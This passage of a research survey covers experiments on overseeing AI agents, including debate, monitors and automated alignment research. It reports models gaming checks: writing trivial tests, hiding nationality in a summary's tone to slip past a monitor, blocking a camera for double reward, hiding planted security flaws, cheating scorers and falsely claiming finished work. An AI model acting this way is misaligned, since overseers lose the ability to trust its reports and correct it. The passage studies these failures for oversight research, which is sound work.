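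The best argument for waiting is that answer keys are getting easier to produce. OpenAI notes that current models make it easier to find flaws in benchmarks. But its own AI investigators reported fewer lax tests than the engineers did, and lax tests would hide a judge's mistakes. Waiting also has drawbacks, because models memorise public benchmarks and the range of tasks on which experts can still judge them is shrinking.

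So the lack of ground truth is mostly a problem to solve before comparing protocols. An experimenter could run agents on a few dozen recent, non-public software tasks. Several engineers would then independently grade every trajectory twice, once for the result and once for how the agent reached it. If they agree on fewer than about nine trajectories in ten, the grades are not yet reliable enough to show a difference between debate and consultancy, and money should go into clearer tasks before more judges.

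## Can agentic oversight experiments be run well now?

A pilot of a few dozen trajectories can show whether graders agree with one another, but not which protocol is better, because oversight protocols usually produce modest gains that take many verdicts to detect. Whether researchers can collect that many depends on how much time and money it takes to produce, read and grade each trajectory.

### How many trajectories, and at what price?

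Suppose judges are right about 75% of the time and the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two protocols. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. If each protocol gets its own set of items, the number needed per protocol is roughly

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average accuracy, d is the difference, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With p = 0.75 and d = 0.05, this gives about 1,200 items per protocol. A 10-point difference needs only about 300. Five points is a realistic target, since training debaters improved the judge's accuracy by only 4 points in the study by Arnesen and colleagues.

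*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, depending on the model, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. The average was similar in 2025, when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Other tasks can cost much more. On Commit0, a software benchmark with 54 tasks, the most expensive model cost $12.48 per task. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that reported costs may not match the cost of running an agent on a full benchmark, so an experimenter should base the budget on a pilot.

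| What the experimenter pays for | Price per item | Price for 1,200 items |
|---|---|---|
| A full debate about a contest program, with AI debaters and an AI judge | 6 cents | $72 |
| A crowd worker's verdict on a reading question | Up to 55 cents | Up to $660 |
| An agent's attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task | $1.43 to $1.87 | $1,700 to $2,200 |
| An agent's attempt at a Commit0 task, using the most expensive model | $12.48 | $15,000 |
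| An engineer's verdict on a trajectory (assuming half an hour at $50 an hour) | $25 | $30,000 |
| An agent's attempt at an open research question | Up to $3,000 | Up to $3.6 million |

The first two prices come from Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen pairing and from Parrish and colleagues, and the last is the model-use budget Kirgis and colleagues gave each research agent. The engineer's price is an assumption, and a long trajectory could take much more than half an hour to read.

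Producing trajectories for software tasks is therefore cheap, and most of the money goes to people. If three engineers graded each of 1,200 trajectories at the assumed rate, the answer key alone would cost $90,000. Open-ended research tasks are too expensive for a comparison of this kind, even before grading.

Experimenters may be able to use existing logs instead of running agents. Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 trajectories with known outcomes from past runs of 75 agent configurations, and Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs. An AI judge could read these at little cost. But the agents were not trying to fool that judge, and many of their failures are easy to spot. Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, without a language model, to predict from a partial trajectory whether the agent would succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, it could stop about 35% of runs early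 with 95% accuracy. It relied mostly on behaviour such as repeating the same edit while the error message stayed the same. A judge could score well on such trajectories just by noticing that an agent is stuck, so experimenters should include a simple classifier as a baseline or use only trajectories that look successful.

The number of different tasks available is a tighter limit. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that each agent attempts five times, giving 445 trajectories per agent. But a judge who misunderstands a task will probably misjudge several attempts at it. If the judge's errors on attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 445 trajectories measure the judge's accuracy about as precisely as 150 independent ones would.

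### Judging the same trajectories twice

The experimenter can reduce these numbers by using the same trajectories for both protocols. In this paired design, items on which both protocols lead to the same verdict do not affect the difference between them. The number of trajectories is roughly

n = 7.85 × c / d²,

where c is the share of items on which the verdicts differ. Two judges who are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors would disagree on 37.5% of items. Detecting a 5-point difference would then take about 1,200 trajectories in total, instead of 2,400. If they disagreed on 20%, it would take about 630, and on 10%, about 310.

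Elasky and colleagues used a paired analysis for their programs and puzzles. In the three successful pairings, debates with and without rebuttals disagreed on at most 6% of questions, so their accuracies could differ by at most six percentage points. Debate and consultancy will probably disagree more often than two versions of debate, so the experimenter should estimate c in a pilot.

Pairing works less well with human judges, who may remember a trajectory from the first time they saw it. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a new interface for following agents by showing each of eight participants one trajectory in the new interface and a different one in an ordinary dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031). But the questions required looking up information, such as how long the agent spent on each activity or which files it produced,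 so the study shows little about whether people would notice that an agent had done something wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this more directly in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants worked with a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts produced a wrong result. In an attempt at another task, an agent ordering a pizza also put garlic puffs and fries in the basket. According to the log, it had added three items, and the participant believed this although the browser showed only two.

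In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The estimated effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size with separate groups would take nearly 500 people per display. Studies with a dozen people can show how reviewers go wrong but are far too small to compare protocols, and a large enough study would be expensive.

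Testing whether debate helps less on trajectories than on questions requires even more data, because the experimenter has to compare two gains, each with its own error. If the verdicts under the two protocols differ on 20% of items, detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes about 1,250 items of each kind, twice as many as measuring one gain. Finding a significant gain on questions but not on trajectories does not show that the gains differ.

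### Relaxing one condition at a time

Elasky and colleagues argue against starting with the hardest tasks, such as long agentic jobs, because "if we start there, we cannot tell whether the reward labels are right". Their experiments used short tasks with clear answers and an automatic check, and involved no training. Their next step is to relax these conditions.

They propose four lines of work. The first is mathematics graded with a rubric, so that each step the rubric covers is a claim the judge can check. The second is debate over coding agents' trajectories, where a critic would help the judge catch undocumented edits, cover-ups, or inconsistencies that don't show at any single step. The third is long tasks without clear answers, such as scientific proposals with hidden confounds. The fourth is debate as a training method, where they would watch whether critics learn to make objections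 that are easier to check.

This order makes a failure easier to explain. Suppose debate helps a judge assess a one-page program but not a week of research by an agent. The critic may have missed the fault in the long record, the fault may have been a matter of opinion, or the answer key may have been wrong. If the researchers had also trained the agent against the judge, the agent may have learned to hide the fault. An experiment that changed only the length would rule out most of these explanations. Changing the four conditions separately also takes only five experiments, including the original, while testing every combination takes sixteen.

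But the order has weaknesses. In the proposed experiment on coding trajectories, the judge would read a longer record, look for different faults and monitor instead of labelling rewards. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge the last of these changes. If debate failed there, it would be unclear which change was responsible, so the experimenter should first lengthen the records while keeping the kind of fault and the use of the verdict the same.

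Researchers who settle the protocol on easy tasks and then carry it forward may also discard a part they need later. With untrained debaters, rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts, so a developer might reasonably drop them. But when Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics in 2026, a weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, and an additional round of debate could make up for it.

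Judging agents also raises problems that judging a single answer does not. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models could recognise useful actions they had overlooked when acting, but only when they were asked whether each action helped to achieve the goal and could see the whole trajectory. A judge that has to approve actions as they happen sees only the trajectory so far. The study did not cover software engineering, where trajectories are longer.

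The judge's accuracy may also change when the agent does. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this for coding and customer-service agents, and its title refers to "version-dependent" errors by AI judges. For the coding tasks, the judge saw a bug report and the submitted patch, and in one variation also the agent's final message. If errors do depend on the agent's version, an accuracy figure for this year's agent may not apply to next year's, and researchers would need to test the judge again even after careful question-answering experiments.

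Waiting also has risks. If the length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it will grow roughly tenfold in a year. Research that went through four stages of a year each would reach trained agents long after developers had to decide how to oversee them. Research on human oversight has already become disconnected from practice, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which says that controlled studies mostly use artificial verification tasks and indirect measures.

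The order of the stages is useful for interpreting results, but researchers don't have to finish one stage before starting the next. One group can study software trajectories with modest resources while others work on mathematics or on training.

### Experiments that already relax a condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacks without having to detect them. In *MONA*, they studied multi-step tasks with training pressure, but the correct verdict was still known.

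Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A step that earns nothing now can therefore be worthwhile because it sets up a later reward. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The agent maximises

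immediate reward + overseer's approval

for each step separately. Under MONA, the room-booking agent would learn to loosen a test early in its work only if the overseer approved of that action in its own right.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Over ten training runs, the model trained in the ordinary way learned to write trivial tests. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests.

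In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it got roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

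The loan result is weaker evidence about monitors than it seems. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so pressure from the monitor may not have caused the hiding.

The MONA paper used a toy grid to test longer sequences. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

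MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. It can also stop an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems. Reward hacking came back when approval depended on what happened after the action, because the model learned to pass nationality to a frozen copy that made the decision.

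These experiments show that researchers can study a problem specific to multi-step work using tiny tasks and five or ten training runs. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, so a judge could easily read everything. The experiments don't show whether a weaker judge could give sound approval to each step of a real software job, as MONA would require.

### Weaker overseers on real code

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used 300 real software tasks from SWE-bench Lite. For each task, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one in up to 4 turns, one in 5 to 8 and one in 9 to 12. For half the tasks, on average, the researchers told the agent to hide a security flaw in the longest attempt. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each patch. Each copy saw the patch and four files picked at random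 from the repository, but had no description of the flaws to look for.

The method adds up how far the overseers' scores for a patch differ from their scores for the shortest attempt, which is always free of planted flaws. It multiplies this penalty by a number λ, subtracts the result from the value of the patch (here, how many turns the agent spent) and picks the patch with the highest total. After each task, it updates λ using

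λ_new = λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the chosen patch contained a planted flaw and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of flawed patches the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In the experiment, λ could not fall below zero. A flawed patch therefore makes the method more cautious, and a clean one makes it slightly less so.

| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by mixing the two extremes at random |
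|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the shortest attempt | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always choose the longest attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, and Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of flawed patches cannot exceed α under their assumptions. But the update rule requires feedback after every task on whether the chosen patch was flawed, which an overseer would not have in the situation scalable oversight is meant for. The proof also holds however poor the overseers are, because a developer who learns about every failure can keep the rate down by falling back on the shortest attempt more often.

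The number of tasks solved is a better test of the overseers. The last column of the table shows how many tasks would be solved if a developer ignored them and chose at random between the shortest and longest attempts, in proportions that gave the same rate of flawed patches. In these rows, the overseers beat this rule by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, or at most about four tasks out of 300, which is too little to show that the weaker models helped much.

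Overman and Bayati also tested the method on two text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, where players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. In one game, the target violation rate was 10% and the actual rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game and a second copy of it identified the violations, so the feedback did not come from a weaker overseer. The researchers list further limits: real developers may learn about failures late or from an unreliable judge, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones, and the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

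### Finding the decisions that need checking

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find which of a coding agent's decisions a user should check. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples, and the right answers are determined differently in each set.

SpecGAP removes some requirements from a software specification and asks the monitor to find behaviour in the code that the shortened specification no longer covers. SilentSwap makes five changes to each repository that contradict the specification but still pass the existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between users and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor has to identify that decision and point to the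 evidence.

These answer keys are reasonably good. After two rounds of review, the human reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the answers. FeedbackTrace is particularly useful because real users decided what counted as a problem, and the researchers didn't have to invent faults.

Eight models took the test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On FeedbackTrace, given the original conversation, they identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of examples. Sorting the evidence into a graph of the agent's behaviour raised this rate by 3 to 12 percentage points for all eight models. There were only 100 examples, so several of these gains come from a few conversations, but gains across all eight models are stronger evidence than any single gain. The measure does not penalise false alarms, which the researchers examine separately.

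For three of the models, the average success rate on this measure fell from 67% on the shortest third of the conversations to 42% on the longest third. Length may not be the only cause, since longer conversations may also contain more complicated work. Still, the conversations averaged about 54,000 tokens, roughly ten times the length of a QuALITY story, and most of the agents people worry about will produce much longer records.

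AgentMonBench shows that researchers can build a careful test of agent oversight now, at least for software. But it tests one monitor at a time, with nobody arguing for or against the agent's work, and it does not deliberately pair a weaker monitor with a stronger agent. So it can measure how well a monitor finds problems alone, which a debate experiment needs as its baseline, but not whether debate would help.

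### Has anyone tried debate on trajectories?

Few experiments have tested debate or critique on agents' trajectories as a form of oversight, and published tests of a full debate before a weaker judge are hard to find. Elasky and colleagues still describe their own test of this kind as a next step.

Theorists have started to use agents as their main example. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) begins with an autonomous agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. Even an expert would struggle to evaluate the agent's full output directly. But researchers still mostly test new protocols on question answering. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces debate with a procedure in which models try to resolve their disagreements and a weak judge verifies the agreed answer. It tests this procedure on three sets of expert-level questions.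 *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weak model give feedback to a stronger one and reports gains on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

Some similar-sounding work has a different purpose. In *SWE-Debate* (2025), several AI agents argue about where a software bug is and how to fix it. Success is measured by how many bugs they fix, and there is no weaker judge whose accuracy could improve. *Opera* (2026) adds a critic to long coding jobs, and it raised success on the attempts that received the critic's notes. But in part of that work the critic passes a stronger model's expertise to a weaker one, which is the reverse of scalable oversight. Stronger agents used the notes to solve more tasks they had previously failed, but they also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved. This matters for oversight because an experiment that only counts the faults a critic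 finds would miss the harm the critic can do.

Researchers now have some of the materials for a proper test. *Counsel* (2026) contains AI judges' criticisms of individual steps in agents' trajectories and human annotations of those criticisms. An experimenter could use it to check whether a critic's objections are sound before showing them to a judge.

A useful first experiment would show a judge the same agents' work in two forms, one with only the bug report and final patch and one with the whole trajectory as well. The judge would give a verdict on each form with and without a critic's objection, so every trajectory would receive four verdicts. If the critic changed about 20% of the verdicts, about 1,250 trajectories would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between the critic's gains in the two forms. Running the agents would cost about $2,000 at SWE-bench prices, and having three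 engineers grade each trajectory would cost about $94,000 at the assumed rate. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 310 trajectories, which would cost about $24,000 to grade.

If the critic helped about as much with patches as with whole trajectories, researchers could use patches for more of their experiments, since patches are shorter and take less effort to judge. If the gain disappeared when the judge saw the whole trajectory, researchers would need to find out whether the critic had missed the fault or the judge had failed to check the critic's objection. They could do this from the recorded arguments, without running the agents again.

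## Is the missing ingredient action, or tasks without a clear right answer?

An experiment comparing patches with whole trajectories would still depend on engineers who can say whether the work is good. In that respect, it would resemble the reading comprehension experiments. A third position is that this resemblance matters more than whether the system acts. On this view, researchers should move toward tasks on which even experts may be unsure of the right verdict, whether or not they involve an agent. In his 2024 talk, Leike said he prefers to think of the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks, not as supervising AI that is smarter than people.

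### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

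Whether a task is fuzzy is a separate matter from whether the AI system has to act:

| | The system gives an answer | The system acts over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | A closed question: "Does this function meet its specification?" | A bug fix with tests: repair the room-booking software |
| Fuzzy | A judgement about evidence: "Do these ten papers show that the new model is safe?" | An open research project: find out why people book rooms and don't turn up |

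Nearly all the debate experiments belong in the top left cell. Replacing QuALITY with SWE-bench would move them to the top right, where someone can still check most of the work. Developers need oversight methods least in the top row. The rows overlap, though, since maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a picture contains a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so their verdicts make a good training signal. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If 15 reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. If they all share a misconception, more reviewers won't help, and a system trained on their verdicts will learn it too.

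### Why errors would survive review

Bowkis and colleagues apply this to a plan that several AI companies favour, in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. The final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They claim that even agents that are not trying to sabotage the work could produce an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

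Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what happens. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then make a fuzzy judgement about how well the results apply to the real system. Charlie Griffin suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. For example, whether an agent would misuse access to a hospital's computers has a definite answer, but testing it directly puts patients at risk. So action and fuzziness are not fully independent, because the danger of an action can make a question fuzzy even when it has a definite answer.

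Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues think that agents' mistakes will be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that few people would make, such as saving a test for scheming as `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model taking it. Reviewers will have more research to read and less time for each piece, and they may eventually be unable to follow some arguments. In most sciences later experiments expose earlier errors, but here a company might deploy an unsafe system before anyone found the mistake.

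This argument rests mostly on first principles, and evidence from current models supports only part of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Evaluators caught these failures on tasks that were easy to check. The figures show that models misreport their work when a task is too hard for them, but the argument depends on how often errors get past careful reviewers, which nobody can measure directly.

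### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every piece of research behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do.

The effect can be large. In an invented example, a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming before reading any papers. Each paper reports one test that the system passed. An honest system passes such a test 90% of the time and a scheming one 45% of the time, so each pass halves the odds of scheming. If the tests are independent, ten passes divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

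Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming system passes every test as easily as an honest one. After n passes, the odds of scheming are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 2ⁿ + 0.1).

The first term in the last bracket shrinks with every new paper, but the 0.1 never does.

| Papers | Probability of scheming if the tests are independent | Probability of scheming if all rely on the shared theory |
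|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, a reviewer who ignores the shared theory underestimates the risk by a factor of about a hundred. Another ten papers make her far more confident, even though they add almost no information.

Debate works for counting primes because the judge can settle each small claim and the claims combine by addition. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither holds for a safety assessment. One of the smaller questions might be how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next system, and experts could disagree about that too. Splitting up the task would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they regard whether it would be as an open question. The answers to the parts would also be probabilities that depend on one another, and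 existing protocols have no good way to combine them.

A debater could help here by pointing out that all ten papers rely on the same theory. The judge can check this short claim by reading the papers, much as a judge of contest programs can check one failing input. But the judge would then have to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong, and the answer depends almost entirely on that estimate. If the chance of error were 1% instead of 10%, the probability of scheming after ten papers would be about 0.3% instead of 2.5%. And if neither debater had noticed the shared theory, it would never come up.

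In this example, a person reads ten papers and gives a probability. No agent has to act, so experimenters could study the problem in a question-answering format. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on forecasts of correlated events, which can be checked against what later happens. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring those by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer results to check and combine. Both ideas are untested, but they need little more than questions with known answers.

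### Turning alignment research into a score

Leike is more hopeful. In a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels. If so, a stronger model that thinks for longer gets no closer to the right label and can't help a weaker judge find it. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. However, Leike gives no figures to support the guess.

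He doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for a solution. In his view, the first goal is a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it. He expects people to be able to read and understand its work. Much of that work already has a numerical measure, and for the rest researchers could write a rubric, train against it and refine it when models exploit it. If models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, they could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results many times. Repetition would deal with results that came from luck but would do little about an assumption that every repetition shares, as the ten papers show.

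Anthropic tested the plan in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) by giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from scalable oversight. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a system that outperforms them. Here the weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. The two models had to judge which of two chat responses was better, or whether a mathematics solution or a program was correct.

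The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, then a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox from a different, deliberately vague starting idea. The agents shared findings and code, and a separate server scored their predictions. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Five days later the agents had reached 0.97, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could submit as often as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that this made the test set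 more like practice material.

The results on new problems are therefore a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programs, still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programs. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, within the margin of error. They attribute this to the simple way they extracted the model's preferences, and they tried only one idea. Still, they concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

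The agents also cheated by finding patterns in the mathematics and programming data that revealed the labels without using the weak model, and by getting correct answers out of the scoring process. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and people had to find and disqualify them. A crisp score did not remove the need for oversight, but it made the cheating easier to recognise because the researchers knew what a legitimate method had to use.

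Anthropic explains that it framed the problem as crisp because it needed an automatic and reliable way to tell whether the agents were making progress. The question of which of two chat responses is better is often fuzzy, and it became crisp only because the experiment treated recorded preferences as correct. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could later train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as deciding what a research project should cover.

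Bowkis and colleagues doubt that later step, because nobody can compute a PGR for a question without correct labels. A high average may also hide the errors that matter. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong where the weak one is uncertain. Overall accuracy does not reveal these cases. Such errors would be most likely on hard fuzzy tasks if human overseers are least reliable there.

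*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up, kept to measurable problems for this reason. It cites Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. For all ten, the agents' top method improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best of those ideas after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

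Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas made no difference. This supports Leike's view that volume can make up for a lack of taste, at least where a benchmark can pick out the good ideas. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They add that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days, so testing each attempted fix would take many long runs. Even researchers who can score their results may then need agentic experiments.

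### Judgement calls inside long tasks

Leike's plan assumes that researchers can identify the fuzzy parts of the work and handle them separately. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, disputed this in a comment on Leike's post. An agent that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which odd results to mention. He thinks every long task that looks crisp is full of such choices, so checking them all is impractical. He added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this safeguard weakens when one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research.

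Suppose the booking company asks an agent whether a new cancellation rule has reduced no-shows. The agent decides whether someone who arrives 40 minutes late counts as a no-show, leaves out the weeks around Christmas, and chooses a chart that starts in March. Every function it writes passes its tests, but its conclusion could still depend on the missing weeks, and the final report may not mention them.

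Leike replied that most of these choices probably don't matter much and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time. He agreed that correlated errors are a worry, and he called getting better fuzzy work out of models one of the plan's biggest weak points. He is probably right that most choices are harmless, but the reviewer has to know which ones are not. If an agent makes 200 choices, five of them matter, and a reviewer checks 20 at random, she has a 59% chance of missing all five. To do better, she has to recognise which choices are important, which is also a fuzzy judgement.

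Some evidence supports Pfau's view. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied failed on judgements of this kind, not on the engineering. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. But that is one researcher's experience, and the Kirgis study was small.

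If Pfau is right, isolated questions will miss much of the problem. An experimenter who asks "Do these results support this conclusion?" has already picked out the judgement that needs checking. An agent's work contains hundreds of such judgements, all unlabelled, and the judge has to find the few that matter. So his argument for studying fuzzy tasks also supports studying agents, because their long records contain these judgements in realistic numbers.

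This supports using agents' records, though not necessarily supervising agents while they work. An experimenter could collect finished data analyses from agents, ask judges to name the choices on which the conclusion depends, and give some judges a critic. Software could then rerun each analysis with a different choice, for example with the Christmas weeks put back, and check whether the conclusion changes. This would give a fairly clear answer key for part of a task that has no clear right answer. It would show which choices mattered but not which option was right, and it would work only where analyses are easy to rerun.

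Overseers would need to supervise an agent while it works if its early choices shape everything that follows. An agent that drops a promising idea on the first day leaves no later work on that idea to inspect, and rerunning six days of research with that one decision reversed could take as much time and compute as the original project.

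## Where do the laboratories, institutes and funders stand?

Few groups can afford to rerun six days of an agent's research with one decision changed. Most of those are large AI companies, government institutes and the funds they contribute to. They explain in published plans why they prefer one kind of experiment, and their spending and publications show how far they have acted on those plans.

### Google DeepMind

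In 2024, Google DeepMind's safety team called amplified oversight one of its three "big bets", alongside interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing models for dangerous capabilities. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, defined the aim as supervising any single situation about as well as a person who completely understood why the AI system produced its output. They said this does not necessarily include supervising large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. A "situation" could be an answer or a whole trajectory, but their debate experiments all used questions.

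Those experiments, on the nine tasks of 2024, had disappointed the team, because in theory a debate about a hidden text should help a judge about as much as reading the text. The team suspected that the judges were the cause, and planned to train them to stand in better for human judges before training the debaters, neither of which required an agent.

By July 2026 the team was "fully in the midgame", as Shah and Farquhar put it, and focused more on getting its work into production. It had previously avoided safety problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. They also want to be ready if near-future Gemini models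 do AI research themselves.

The clearest move towards agents is in monitoring, which the team made a priority for empirical research because it thought developers might soon need it. The team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into agents that Google uses internally. Much of its research concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Shah and Farquhar argue that a model often has to write down its reasoning to complete a difficult task, so the reasoning can give a monitor some information.

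The amplified oversight team spends most of its effort on debate experiments, "especially more recently", and had not yet published that work in July. According to FAR.AI's summary of a March meeting, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Rory Greig of Google DeepMind showed that debate can reduce reward hacking when an AI judge provides the training signal. The 2026 experiment on competition mathematics by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested the same claim and is presumably part of this work. So the team did go on to train debaters, at least partly on question answering. DeepMind's monitoring work, where the need is immediate, includes agents. Its public work on debate has stayed with tasks that have an answer key, though the unpublished experiments may include agents.

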